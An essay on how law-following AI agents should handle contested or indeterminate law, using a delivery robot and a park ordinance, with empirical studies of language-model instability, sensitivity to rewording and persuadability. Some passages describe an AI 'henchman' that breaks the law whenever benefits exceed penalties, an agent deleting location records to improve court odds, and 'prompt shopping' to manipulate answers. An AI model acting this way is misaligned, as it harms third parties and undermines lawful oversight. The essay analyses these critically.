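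### One reading, many agents

Lawyers disagree about how to read statutes. Textualists concentrate on the ordinary meaning of the words, while purposivists give more weight to the law's purpose. In the park, a textualist might stop a motorised machine on wheels, while a purposivist might let a slow, quiet one through. The workshop proceedings raise the question of which approach a law-following AI should take. Whichever one designers choose, their agents will apply it automatically and on a large scale.

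To see the effect of scale, suppose any reader of the ordinance has an 80% chance of getting the robot's case right, and 1,000 robots arrive at 1,000 parks with the same ordinance.

| Who reads the ordinance | Expected mistakes | What is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent readers | 200 | Almost always between 160 and 240 mistakes |
| 1,000 copies of one agent that all read it the same way | 200 | An 80% chance of no mistakes and a 20% chance of 1,000 |

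The average is the same, so scale makes no difference if each mistake does the same harm however many others occur, but it makes a large difference if the mistakes do more harm together than they would separately. A park can cope with a few robots that should not be there, but it may no longer be quiet if every delivery company sends them through at once. Dworkin's argument about developing the law also depends on some variety, because a court can compare what happens when some citizens cross the park and others go around. It has much less to compare if all the agents do the same thing.

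But uniformity has advantages. A single mistake that 1,000 agents share is easier to notice than 200 scattered ones, and the developer can correct it with one update. A mixture of textualist and purposivist agents would also be unfair, because whether a parcel could cross the park would depend on which company's software the owner had bought. Dworkin objected to checkerboard laws for much the same reason. Kolt and colleagues add that language models generate their output partly at random, which could make decisions more arbitrary even within one system.

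Courts could also correct a shared reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could then change how every law-following agent interpreted a law. That judge's personal philosophy would have enormous effects, and people would have a strong incentive to pressure her. They suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes first. Congress has used three-judge panels for some election cases, where public acceptance of the result is especially important.

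The objection from scale is compatible with the law having a right answer. If the designers have found the right method, their agents spread correct readings widely. The objection is stronger if critics of the right-answer view are correct, because the designers' choice then settles, for everyone who deals with their agents, a question the law left open. That comes close to legislating without a legislature's vote.

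### A fallible imitation of an ideal reader

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, in "Interpretation and Institutions" (2003), argued that legal theorists pay too much attention to how an ideal judge, such as Hercules, would read a text, and that they should also ask how well real institutions can carry out a method and how it affects everyone else. A judge who knows that she often errs when she looks beyond the words of a statute may do better to follow the words closely, even though Hercules would not.

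This sounds odd, because a closer imitation of a perfect reader should presumably give better results. But an ambitious method can introduce mistakes into easy cases, a risk that Dworkin acknowledged. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 legal questions, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Method | Mistakes in 900 easy cases | Mistakes in 100 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
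| Imitate Hercules every time | 36 (4%) | 30 (30%) | 66 |
| Follow the text and the closest precedent | 9 (1%) | 40 (40%) | 49 |
| Imitate Hercules in hard cases only | 9 | 30 | 39 |

The ambitious method is better in hard cases but makes more mistakes overall, because easy cases are much more common. The last row assumes that the agent can always tell which cases are hard, and an agent that misjudged this would lose some of the benefit.

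Dworkin gave a similar answer in a 1997 article, "In Praise of Theory", where he said that ordinary lawyers work from the inside out. They start with the problem in front of them and turn to more general principles only if something forces them to, whereas Hercules can start with a theory of everything. So Dworkin did not ask working judges to use the first row of the table. His answer still depends on the lawyer noticing when a deeper question has come up and not being too easily persuaded that one has.

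Whether an AI agent should imitate Hercules is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may change as models improve. An agent can already read far more law than a human judge can in the same time, which removes one of the differences between real judges and Hercules. Good judgment is harder to acquire. The workshop proceedings mention research showing that judges often intentionally leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A model that learns from opinions may therefore learn how judges justify their conclusions but not how they reach them.

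The agent's situation matters as well as its ability, because it may hear only from a principal who wants a particular result. If principals discover that the agent responds to arguments about purpose, they will supply such arguments, good or bad. Sunstein and Vermeule had this sort of wider effect in mind. A simple rule gives a principal less to argue about, though it will sometimes stop harmless robots. Cox's work on machine judges also suggests that permanently building in one simple method would create its own problems.

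Like the objection from scale, this one is about the agent, not about whether right answers exist. The table even counts mistakes in hard cases, which is possible only if those cases have right answers. Someone who doubts that they do could use the same argument, but would have to count bad consequences instead of wrong answers.

### When equally able readers disagree

Suppose the agent concludes that the robot may cross, and a lawyer who is just as good at reading ordinances concludes that it may not. Philosophers call this peer disagreement. The agent could keep its view or treat the disagreement as evidence that it may have made a mistake.

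The second response can change the agent's route. Suppose that each reader is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the two answers looked equally likely before anyone read the ordinance. If *a* readers (including the agent) think the crossing is lawful and *d* think it is unlawful, then the odds that it is lawful are:

4^(*a* − *d*) to 1

The agent in the earlier example crossed only if the chance of illegality was below 30%.

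| What the agent knows | Chance that crossing is illegal | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own reading, which favours crossing | 20% | Cross |
| One equally able lawyer disagrees | 50% | Detour |
| Two equally able lawyers disagree | 80% | Detour |
| One equally able lawyer agrees | About 6% | Cross |
| An exact copy of the agent agrees | 20% | Cross |

The last row matters for AI agents because it would be easy to ask a hundred copies of a model for a second opinion. If the copies share the same training and blind spots, their agreement adds little or nothing.

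Taken too far, this reasoning would prevent anyone from having a view about a hard case, since hard cases are by definition the ones competent lawyers disagree about. William Baude and Ryan Doerfler proposed a limit in "Arguing with Friends" (2018), arguing that a judge should give significant weight to disagreement from her "methodological friends", the people who share her basic method of interpretation. A textualist should hesitate when other textualists disagree with her. Disagreement from a purposivist gives her no new information, because she already knew that purposivists read statutes differently and has presumably decided that they are wrong.

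In the park example, a purposivist agent could discount a lawyer who cares only about the dictionary meaning of "vehicle". It should give more weight to a lawyer who agrees that quiet and safety are what matter but still concludes that the robot must go around the park. She may have noticed something the agent missed, such as how many robots would follow the first one.

This proposal is sensible for judges, who have often spent years defending a method. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may sound like a textualist in one conversation and a purposivist in the next, though experiments are needed to show how models actually behave. Without a stable method, an agent cannot easily identify its methodological friends, and it has little basis for dismissing anyone's disagreement as something it has already taken into account. An agent might claim to have better judgment than the lawyers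 who disagree with it, but in hard cases nobody has a set of known correct answers that could confirm this.

Peer disagreement gives the agent a reason to doubt its conclusion, but not to doubt that the law has an answer. The calculation makes sense only if there is an answer for the readers to get right or wrong. If the ordinance really supports both answers, the agent and the lawyer have made different choices and neither is mistaken.

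### Agents that work for the government

Whether an AI agent should act on its own reading of the law is hardest to assess when the agent exercises government power. The US president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, though the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually do this for him. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring the government's AI agents to follow the law would intrude on this power, since an agent might refuse to act on an official interpretation.

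If the agent always accepted the official interpretation, a president who wanted to do something illegal would need only a compliant lawyer to write an opinion. If the agent always preferred its own reading, software trained by a private company could veto the government's legal position on a question that reasonable lawyers dispute. Courts would often have no chance to correct either problem.

Dworkin accepted that citizens cannot insist that their government always reach the right answers about their rights. In a later essay in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that they can at least insist that it try. An agent could apply a similar standard to official interpretations of the law. It would follow an interpretation that a competent lawyer could defend in good faith, even if it preferred another, and refuse to act on one that no competent lawyer could defend.

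This standard still requires the agent to use its own judgment, but its task is easier than Hercules's because it only has to recognise a bad theory, not rank two good ones. Dworkin's critics find that ranking the least credible part of his method, but people who reject the one-right-answer thesis, including Hart, Finnis and Solum, agree that the law rules out many readings. The standard would let through some illegal acts that had a respectable argument behind them, and a determined administration could hire people to make weak arguments look respectable, as the campaign against the 2010 health-care law suggests. The standard would be most useful against orders so plainly illegal that no amount of legal work could produce a serious defence.

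## What an agent should do if the law gives no answer

Suppose the agent at the park gate concludes that the ordinance and the two precedents support both answers equally well. It still has to pick a route, and its conclusion about the law does not tell it how. Williams would let it choose arbitrarily, provided it then stuck to its choice. Most designers would want something less capricious, and they could draw at least three policies from the claim that the law is indeterminate:

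- Principal's choice: the agent does what its principal wants whenever a respectable legal argument supports it.
- Referral: the agent treats the choice as political and passes it to a human who has to answer for it.
- Prediction: the agent does only what it expects a court would allow.

The critical legal scholars of the 1970s and 1980s wrote about judges, lawyers and law teachers, so applying any of these policies to an AI agent is an inference from their work. Still, some of what they wrote about human lawyers is relevant to which policy an agent should follow, and it counts most clearly against principal's choice.

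### Letting the principal choose

The argument for principal's choice is that an agent should be loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law, and if both answers are legally acceptable, crossing the park breaks no law. How much the policy permits depends on how often the law is indeterminate. Solum accepts weak versions of the indeterminacy thesis but denies that they have the radical implications of the strong one. If he is right, the principal gets her way in a limited set of cases, but she gets it in nearly every case she cares about if Tushnet was right that a skilled lawyer can reach any result in any interesting case.

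Lawyers in court work somewhat like this. Each presents the best argument for her client, the other side answers, and a judge decides. But at the park gate nobody argues for the walkers, and nobody reviews the agent's argument before the agent acts on it.

Duncan Kennedy rejected a similar policy even for human lawyers. In a 1986 speech, published in Spanish as *La responsabilidad de los abogados por la justicia de sus casos* (Kennedy 2008), he told graduating law students to turn away a client if they believed the client's success would do more harm than good, even if the client was acting lawfully and the lawyer would break no professional rule. For example, he thinks a lawyer should refuse to draw up the papers for a property company that lawfully buys 100 homes, where 400 poor people live, to turn them into 40 apartments for 80 young professionals.

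Kennedy's reasoning depends partly on the law having gaps. Lawyers fill those gaps and resolve ambiguities when they argue, draft and negotiate, so they help to make the law. He thinks they can't disclaim responsibility for its content because a client paid for it or a judge made the final decision. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have taken the work. An agent that crosses the park because its principal is in a hurry has also resolved an ambiguity in her favour.

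Kennedy's advice does not fully apply to an agent. It is about choosing clients, and the delivery agent already has a principal. Kennedy thinks a lawyer who has taken a case is largely bound to fight for the client. His advice also relies on lawyers having different consciences. He tells opponents of abortion not to help a clinic rent premises, and supporters of abortion rights not to help a landlord evict one. He expects to disagree with many of the resulting choices but thinks the overall pattern would be better than one that depends only on money. If a single company's model did most of the legal work, its one set of moral views could leave some people without legal help. Kennedy does, however, make an exception for a client who would otherwise have no lawyer and would suffer an injustice as a result.

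### Referring the choice to someone accountable

*Legal Indeterminacy*, an article on the movement, reports Joseph Singer's explanation of why judges need people to believe that law is determinate. Without that belief, he argues, nobody would think that judges were applying existing law instead of creating it. In his view, a judge who claims that the law forced her decision is hiding her own part in it.

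In "The Player and the Cards," Singer argued that people can hold moral commitments, and argue about them, without a rational foundation that proves them correct. He did not conclude that any decision is as good as another. In his view, people have to take responsibility for their choices because no method can determine those choices for them.

He was partly answering the charge that such views amount to nihilism. Chow (1990) describes legal nihilists as people who think we must decide by commitment and conviction instead of reason, and argues that nihilism is unacceptable even by those standards. Whether or not this criticism holds for judges, an AI agent has a more basic difficulty with deciding by conviction. A judge's convictions are her own and she can be criticized or lose her position because of them, whereas an agent's dispositions come from its training and it cannot pay a fine or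 lose an election.

This suggests an argument for referral. If somebody must take responsibility for a legal choice, and software can't, then a human should make the choice. But Singer did not draw this conclusion. He wanted the people who make legal choices to admit that they are choosing and to accept responsibility for it. A judge who sent every hard case back to the legislature would be avoiding that responsibility.

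A designer who adopts referral must also decide whom the agent should ask. If it asks its principal, referral becomes principal's choice with the addition of a warning. The warning is useful because the robot's owner then knowingly accepts the risk of a fine, but she isn't accountable to the walkers, whereas the city's parks department is accountable to both her and them through the elected council. Justice Kagan reasoned similarly in her *Loper Bright* dissent, which would have left unresolved policy questions to government agencies.

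So the agent might ask the parks department whether slow delivery robots may use the paths. An informal "yes" might not bind a court, but the department can consider all the other robots that may follow this one, and the public can hold it to account. The department may take weeks to reply, so the agent also needs a default, and the obvious one is to go around the park.

In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes consult human lawyers, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make it far less efficient. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) has a similar worry about OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which at its launch in 2025 asked users for permission before any consequential action. He thinks this may have been wise at first but will not work in the long run if such assistants are to be really useful. This objection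 to asking humans is weaker for questions that recur, because one answer about delivery robots could cover thousands of trips.

O'Keefe outlined a compromise in 2022, which Boeglin reproduces. Under it, the agent refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an act may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information, without slanting it, to a "Counselor", which could be a human or another AI system. The Counselor estimates the legal consequences, and the agent weighs them against the benefit to its principal.

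The final step gives the decision back to the agent. It resembles the reasoning of an AI henchman, which weighs legal consequences against benefits for every act, including clearly illegal ones. Limiting this weighing to doubtful acts is an improvement, but the agent would still go ahead whenever the benefit exceeded the likely fine, unless the wrong of breaking the law counted as a "legal consequence".

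Dworkin would object to referral for a different reason. He distinguished arguments of principle, which concern people's rights, from arguments of policy, which concern the community's goals. If the owner has a right to use the path, an official should not take that right away because voters dislike robots. On this view, calling a hard case political denies the parties something they are already entitled to by law. The objection matters less if the official's answer is provisional, since the owner can still take her claim to court.

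### Predicting a court's ruling

An agent that follows its own reading of the law may reach unorthodox conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide.

They trace the idea to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Holmes wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for doing or not doing certain things. He recommended looking at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about what the courts will do to him.

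Holmes's bad man, who is much like an AI henchman, predicts how courts will rule and breaks a law when the benefit is greater than the expected penalty. A law-following agent would make the same forecast but treat a predicted ruling against an act as a reason to refuse, even if the fine were trivial.

The main reason for deferring to courts is their authority. Courts resolve disputes whether the law is controversial or indeterminate, so designers can adopt the prediction approach without first agreeing about Dworkin. O'Keefe and colleagues add that American lawyers widely accept the Supreme Court's declaration in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that it is the courts' job to say what the law is. Conscientious people therefore give weight to a court's interpretation even if they were not parties to the case. Some scholars, known as departmentalists, reject the courts' supremacy and think the president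 and Congress may interpret the Constitution for themselves. An agent that always followed its forecast of the courts would in effect side against them.

The approach is also attractive for technical reasons. Boeglin points out that under Holmes's definition of law, which Boeglin calls controversial, a machine might learn the law by observing judges, much as some AI systems infer a person's goal from her behavior. Developers could also check an agent's forecasts against later rulings, whereas they have no similar way to check its claims about right answers in hard cases.

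### The *Erie* guess

Federal judges in the United States already have to predict other courts' rulings. A federal court can often hear a case between people from different states, but since *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938) it has generally had to apply state law. If the state's own decisions do not settle the point, the federal judge makes what lawyers call an "*Erie* guess", a prediction of how the state's highest court would rule.

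For example, suppose a walker trips over a delivery robot, breaks her leg and sues the owner, who lives in another state, for a large sum. The courts of the state where she fell have never decided what care a delivery robot's owner owes to pedestrians. A federal judge hearing the case would look for clues in that state's decisions on similar questions, then rule as she thought its highest court would, even if she preferred another rule.

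O'Keefe and colleagues use this practice to show how the law can limit a forecast. They cite law professor Stephen Sachs's remark that a federal judge could not properly base an *Erie* guess on a belief that the state court's swing justice is easy to bribe. Similarly, an AI agent should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Any of these might change the outcome of a case, but none seems to affect whether the conduct was legal.

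If the agent expects a 70% chance that a court would rule against the robot's owner, but could reduce this to 20% by deleting the robot's location records, it must still use 70%. It should also assume that the case will reach court, because an agent that counted on nobody suing would again be acting like a henchman.

The analogy is imperfect because a federal judge makes her prediction in better conditions than an agent does. She hears both sides and gives reasons, and the state's highest court can reject her view in a later case. In most states she can also send that court the question instead of predicting its answer, a procedure called certification. The agent may hear only from its principal, and a court might never correct it. But certification shows that prediction and referral can work together. The agent could act on its prediction for a single delivery and ask the city if the question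 kept coming up.

### Questions that no court will hear

A forecast of court decisions is least useful where courts do not decide, as with many of the legal rules that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would struggle to use predictions to reason about such rules.

American courts have usually declined to decide whether a president needed Congress's approval to use military force abroad. An AI agent helping to plan such an operation might correctly predict that a court would dismiss any lawsuit. If it treated that prediction as permission, it would help with nearly anything in an area where courts seldom intervene.

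The agent could instead ask the better question of how a court would rule if it had to decide the merits. But the agent would have few relevant rulings to learn from, and its forecast would depend heavily on its own reading of the Constitution. An agent in government therefore needs another standard for such questions, such as refusing to act on interpretations that no competent lawyer could defend.

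### Error and ideology

Even where courts do rule, Dworkin's followers have reasons to distrust prediction. On Dworkin's account, a judge can't find out what the law requires by predicting her own decision, because she still needs reasons to rule one way or the other. Hart also criticised prediction theories for misdescribing how judges use rules.

This is a good objection to the claim that law consists of predictions, but it hardly affects an agent that is not a judge, because the agent is predicting someone else's decision, as a lawyer does when she advises a client. The objection would become more serious if courts began to rely on the same AI models, since an agent could then be predicting the output of a copy of itself.

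Dworkin's followers can also object that an agent may accurately predict a ruling that is legally mistaken. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed public schools to make pupils salute the flag, and in 1943 it reversed itself. Between those decisions, an agent that predicted court rulings would have told pupils to salute. If the later decision was right, that advice was wrong about the Constitution even though it correctly predicted how courts would rule.

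Critical legal scholars would say the risk is ideological. If judges decide alike largely because of their similar backgrounds, as Kairys thought, a forecast based on past rulings will reflect their shared political preferences as well as their legal reasoning. Agents that acted on such forecasts would apply those preferences in thousands of situations that no judge had considered. Singer's point about responsibility adds to the concern. A judge who dislikes robots must at least sign an opinion and defend it, but if agents stay out of the park because they expect her to rule against them, her dislike takes effect without her having to justify it.

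O'Keefe and colleagues answer critics of the prediction theory of law by arguing that a forecast of how courts will rule can guide action even if the theory is false. An accountant who thinks the courts have misread a tax deduction may still advise her client not to claim it, without changing her mind about what the statute means.

This fully answers the objection that a judge cannot predict herself. It partly answers the worry about error, because an agent acting on its own reading will also make mistakes, and may make more of them. It does much less to answer the worry about ideology, because the effects of many agents acting on forecasts don't depend on what anyone believes about the nature of law.

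A designer might try to remove ideology from the forecast, as O'Keefe and colleagues remove bribery. A judge's dislike of robots, like a bribe, does not make the crossing illegal, so it seems the agent should ignore it. But if the agent ignores everything that does not bear on legality, it will be predicting an ideal judge, which is very close to giving its own best reading of the law. And if the critics are right that the legal materials support both answers, nothing will be left to determine how the ideal judge would rule.

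The *Erie* guess suggests a workable middle position. An agent could consider courts' published decisions and reasoning but ignore gossip about particular judges. Those decisions may still reflect judges' politics, so this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Predictions also come without reasons. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues call predicting judgments a crucial task for law-following AI but "not the whole picture", because explanations are so important in law. An owner who learns only that she has a 70% chance of losing can't tell whether the agent has misunderstood a precedent. The proceedings describe one possible remedy, which is to have a system graph the links between legal arguments and a conclusion so that people can check each step. Researchers have applied this technique to American trade secret law and the rules on who owns a wild animal.

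### Probably lawful, but likely to lose

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that crossing the park is illegal but a 70% chance that a court would rule against the owner. If the law has a right answer, these figures imply something about the court. Let *a* be the chance that the court rules against the owner if the crossing is illegal, and *b* the chance that it does so if the crossing is lawful. Then:

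0.40*a* + 0.60*b* = 0.70

Even if the court never excuses an illegal crossing (*a* = 1), *b* must be 0.50, so the agent has to believe that the court would get a lawful crossing wrong at least half the time. It may have good evidence for this, such as a long record of local rulings against delivery companies on weak grounds. Without such evidence, it should probably treat its forecast of how the judges will rule as a reason to doubt its own reading of the law.

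If the law has no right answer, the two figures need not conflict. The 40% might be the share of acceptable readings that forbid the crossing, and judges might favour those readings more often.

The policies give these instructions:

| Policy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Own reading, by Dworkin's standard for citizens | Crosses, because the case for legality is stronger |
| Principal's choice | Crosses, if the owner still wants to |
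| Referral | Goes around until the parks department answers |
| Prediction | Goes around |

The owner told the agent to take the quickest lawful route. Her instruction does not make clear whether she wants a route that is probably lawful but that a court would probably rule against. Boeglin cites a rule of agency law that an agent who should realise that the principal's instructions have conflicting interpretations must ordinarily ask her before acting. So even under principal's choice, the agent should tell the owner about both figures.

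The results change if the agent also considers the stakes. As in the earlier threshold calculation, a violation counts as a loss of 100 and the detour as a loss of 30. The expected loss from crossing is 40 if the agent uses its own reading and 70 if it uses the forecast. Both are more than 30, so the agent takes the detour either way. The two methods give different routes only if the loss from the detour is between 40 and 70.

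The agent can also use each figure for a different part of the loss. Suppose that, of the 100, breaking the law counts as 80 and the fine as 20. The chance of illegality matters for the first part and the chance of losing for the second. If the case is certain to reach court, the expected loss is:

(0.40 × 80) + (0.70 × 20) = 46

On this calculation, an agent that follows its own reading of the law still uses the forecast, because the owner must pay the fine even if the court is mistaken. A strict prediction approach would instead apply the 70% to the whole loss.

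### Boeglin on incomplete law

Boeglin proposes that developers use law as a "coach" for AI systems as well as a constraint on them. For example, a system could learn from the law of agency how to interpret its user's instructions. He considers the objection that law is an incomplete guide because it forbids some acts but often leaves open which permitted act to choose.

Boeglin thinks this would be a strong objection if AI systems acted independently. But he expects most of them to act on someone's behalf for the foreseeable future, and extensive law governs how an agent should serve a principal. When the law gives no further guidance, the agent could defer to its principal's ethical views, as human agents often do, or ask a person in real time. Boeglin also mentions looking for deeper moral principles in the law, as Dworkin would, or switching to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism,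 though he notes that no such theory is universally accepted.

This is a good answer to the objection he considers. If two streets around the park are both lawful, the owner can decide whether she prefers the faster one or the cheaper one. But the answer does not settle a contested crossing, because lawyers disagree about whether the crossing is permitted. An agent that assumed it was, and then deferred to the owner, would be following principal's choice, even though the walkers, who bear some of the risk, are not its principals.

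Boeglin argues that developers can and should give AI systems ethical commitments beyond what the law demands, so that they do more than avoid liability. He criticises Bryan Casey's claim in "Amoral Machines" that profit-seeking companies will design robots to behave like Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Boeglin replies that legal reasoning itself depends on values from outside the law.

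He acknowledges that law is not always determinate in advance, but sets aside the debate over whether AI systems could decide hard cases. He thinks an agent that uses law to guide its own conduct needs less legal skill than a judge and raises fewer procedural concerns, because it doesn't resolve disputes in ways that bind other people. That is true of the delivery agent, but a pedestrian could still trip over its robot.

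Boeglin answers critics who call the law inconsistent by arguing that inconsistency often obscures the law's broad purposes more than its application to particular facts. This seems right about a delivery van in the park. It is less reassuring about the robot, because lawyers need the ordinance's purposes to decide whether the robot is a vehicle.

He discusses a distinction that could still help the agent. Some legal philosophers, following Jeremy Bentham, separate conduct rules, which guide the public, from decision rules, which tell officials how to judge cases. On this view, the preamble's concern for quiet and safety might guide people in the park, while the ban on "vehicles" gives courts a test to apply. The agent could then avoid crowded paths and slow down near walkers without knowing what counts as a vehicle. But even if the robot took this care, a court might still rule that it is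 a vehicle and fine its owner.

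## How language models handle contested legal questions

Whichever policy designers choose for unsettled law, a language model will have to carry it out consistently. An agent that acts on its own reading of the law should reach the same conclusion each time it considers the same question, and an agent that predicts a court's ruling should make the same prediction however its principal words the instruction. Researchers have begun to test whether models are this consistent.

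Some judges already consult models about what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that his question presupposed that one correct answer existed and that a capable model could supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption, and the experiments mainly test it too.

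The results are not reliable evidence about the first assumption. A model giving both answers does not reliably show that the law supports both, nor does agreement among all the models reliably show that their answer is right.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names to make the case harder for other models to recognise. They asked three models each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature (which controls how random the output is) set to zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

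| Model | Unstable on | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% of questions | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The models either upheld the limit by finding that it met this test or struck it down by finding that it did not. These answers illustrate well the critical legal scholars' claim that the same materials can support opposite opinions.

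But the law did not cause the change of answer, because the question was identical each time. The cause was probably something like the order in which the computers added rounded numbers, or small differences between servers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not check this because the models are proprietary. If gaps in the law were responsible, the same questions should have made all three models change their answers. Only 24 of the 500 questions did, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the models' stability was only weakly correlated (0.12 to 0.18). Some questions may be closer calls than others, but most of the instability was specific to one model.

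The low agreement with the courts doesn't show that the cases lacked right answers either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to give both sides' arguments equal strength, which removes some of what might make one side better, whereas Hercules would want the full record. A court's decision is also an imperfect measure of the right answer, since an appeal or a settlement could have changed the outcome. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) treats this as a problem with the data used to train and test models, separate from the philosophical debate about whether the law has an answer.

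Human judges vary too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a well-known but disputed study in which parole boards became less generous as a session went on. We don't know how the models' instability compares with a judge's, because nobody can put the same case to a judge 20 times and have the judge forget it each time.

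An agent could reduce this kind of noise by running the park question 20 times and taking the majority answer. That would show which way the model leans, but it would not improve the model's legal judgment. Polling several models may mostly reveal a shared lean, since the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than any of them agreed with the courts.

All these figures describe models from 2024. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14. Their percentages should not be applied to 2026 models, which may or may not be much steadier.

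### Rewording the question

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same legal question in different words. They used 138 invented insurance disputes and nine phrasings, from a plain "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" to versions that reversed the options or asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and 14 models with openly published weights, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

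Across 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model gave the same judgment under all nine phrasings in only nine. This result depends on a strict standard and on some weak models. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the phrasings also contain double negatives, which people find hard too. But even without the four most disruptive phrasings, the judgments were unanimous only 33% of the time.

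Three of the smaller models were perfectly consistent in a different way, each giving the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plainest phrasing, regardless of the facts.

More than 1,300 Americans judged the same disputes in an earlier study. GPT-4's answers to the plainest phrasing predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes when the researchers used the cut-off most favourable to it. A program that always output "covered" would have been right in 61%. Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

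Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial stage of learning from text because Newsom had argued that the quantity of that text made models useful. Their results are good evidence against his argument, but they provide much less evidence about recent models that reason at length before answering.

The law professor Jonathan Choi tested five contract disputes, each reworded 2,000 times. *Generative Gap Filling* recalculates his results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The answer changed in at most 3% of rewordings for two disputes and in 2% to 9% for a third. For the other two, it changed in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%.

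If a model's answer about the park ordinance changes with the wording of the request, the model is at fault, and the change does not show that the law is indeterminate. Believers in right answers and sceptics should agree on this, because the ordinance means the same thing however the robot's owner phrases her request. If there is one right answer, a model that switches must be wrong at least some of the time. Even if the ordinance supports both answers, the phrasing is no reason to prefer one of them.

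The two disputes with high rates in Choi's test may well have been closer than the others, because a model's answer is easier to change when it only slightly favors one side. But the rates show which disputes are close for the model, and the law may be evenly balanced on different disputes or on none.

This fault is also a security problem for an agent. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. An owner who wants her robot to cross could do this without making a legal argument.

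### Following the better advocate

Arguments, unlike phrasing, ought to be able to change a judge's mind. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far arguments change language models' decisions. They used 15 appeals on which judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Suttle and Lillis then showed pairs of opposing arguments to 20 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked each to decide the case.

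Advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so if skill made no difference, each should have won about half the time. In every set-up, the strongest advocate beat the weakest more often than that, winning between 63% and 91% of the time depending on which model was judging. The figures were roughly 66% to 79% for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 90% for DeepSeek's chat model.

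Some of this is what a good judge would do, because a strong advocate may raise a point the judge had missed. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low score can be a bad sign, since some models may resist persuasion because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Still, the facts and the law in each case stayed the same, and it is hard to believe that the merits justified a swing as large as 90 to 10.

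An agent at the park gate usually hears only from its principal. Suttle and Lillis found that models respond differently to a single persuader than to two competing ones, so their main figures don't apply directly to this agent. A designer could have a second model argue for the walkers before the agent decides, but the agent's route might then depend partly on which model argued better.

### Steady answers that come from training

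A model can also be very consistent for reasons unrelated to any right answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. Each system advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and compensating the other side in full. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

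Whether to break a contract is partly a business or moral question, so this is not a clean example of a hard case. But it shows that one model can give the same answer almost every time while another consistently gives the opposite answer. Someone who had tested only GPT-5 might have concluded that the question had an obvious answer. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape language models, which makes them unreliable for determining what words mean.

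Agreement among many models is not much safer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The examiners and models all agreed where the grading rules specified what to do. Where the rules didn't, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave grades in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority, and none consistently adopted the other reading.

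These were grading rules, and the majority was only two examiners to one, but anyone who consulted only the models would have missed a reading that a qualified examiner held and applied consistently. If delivery agents behaved the same way, a thousand of them might treat an open question about the park as settled.

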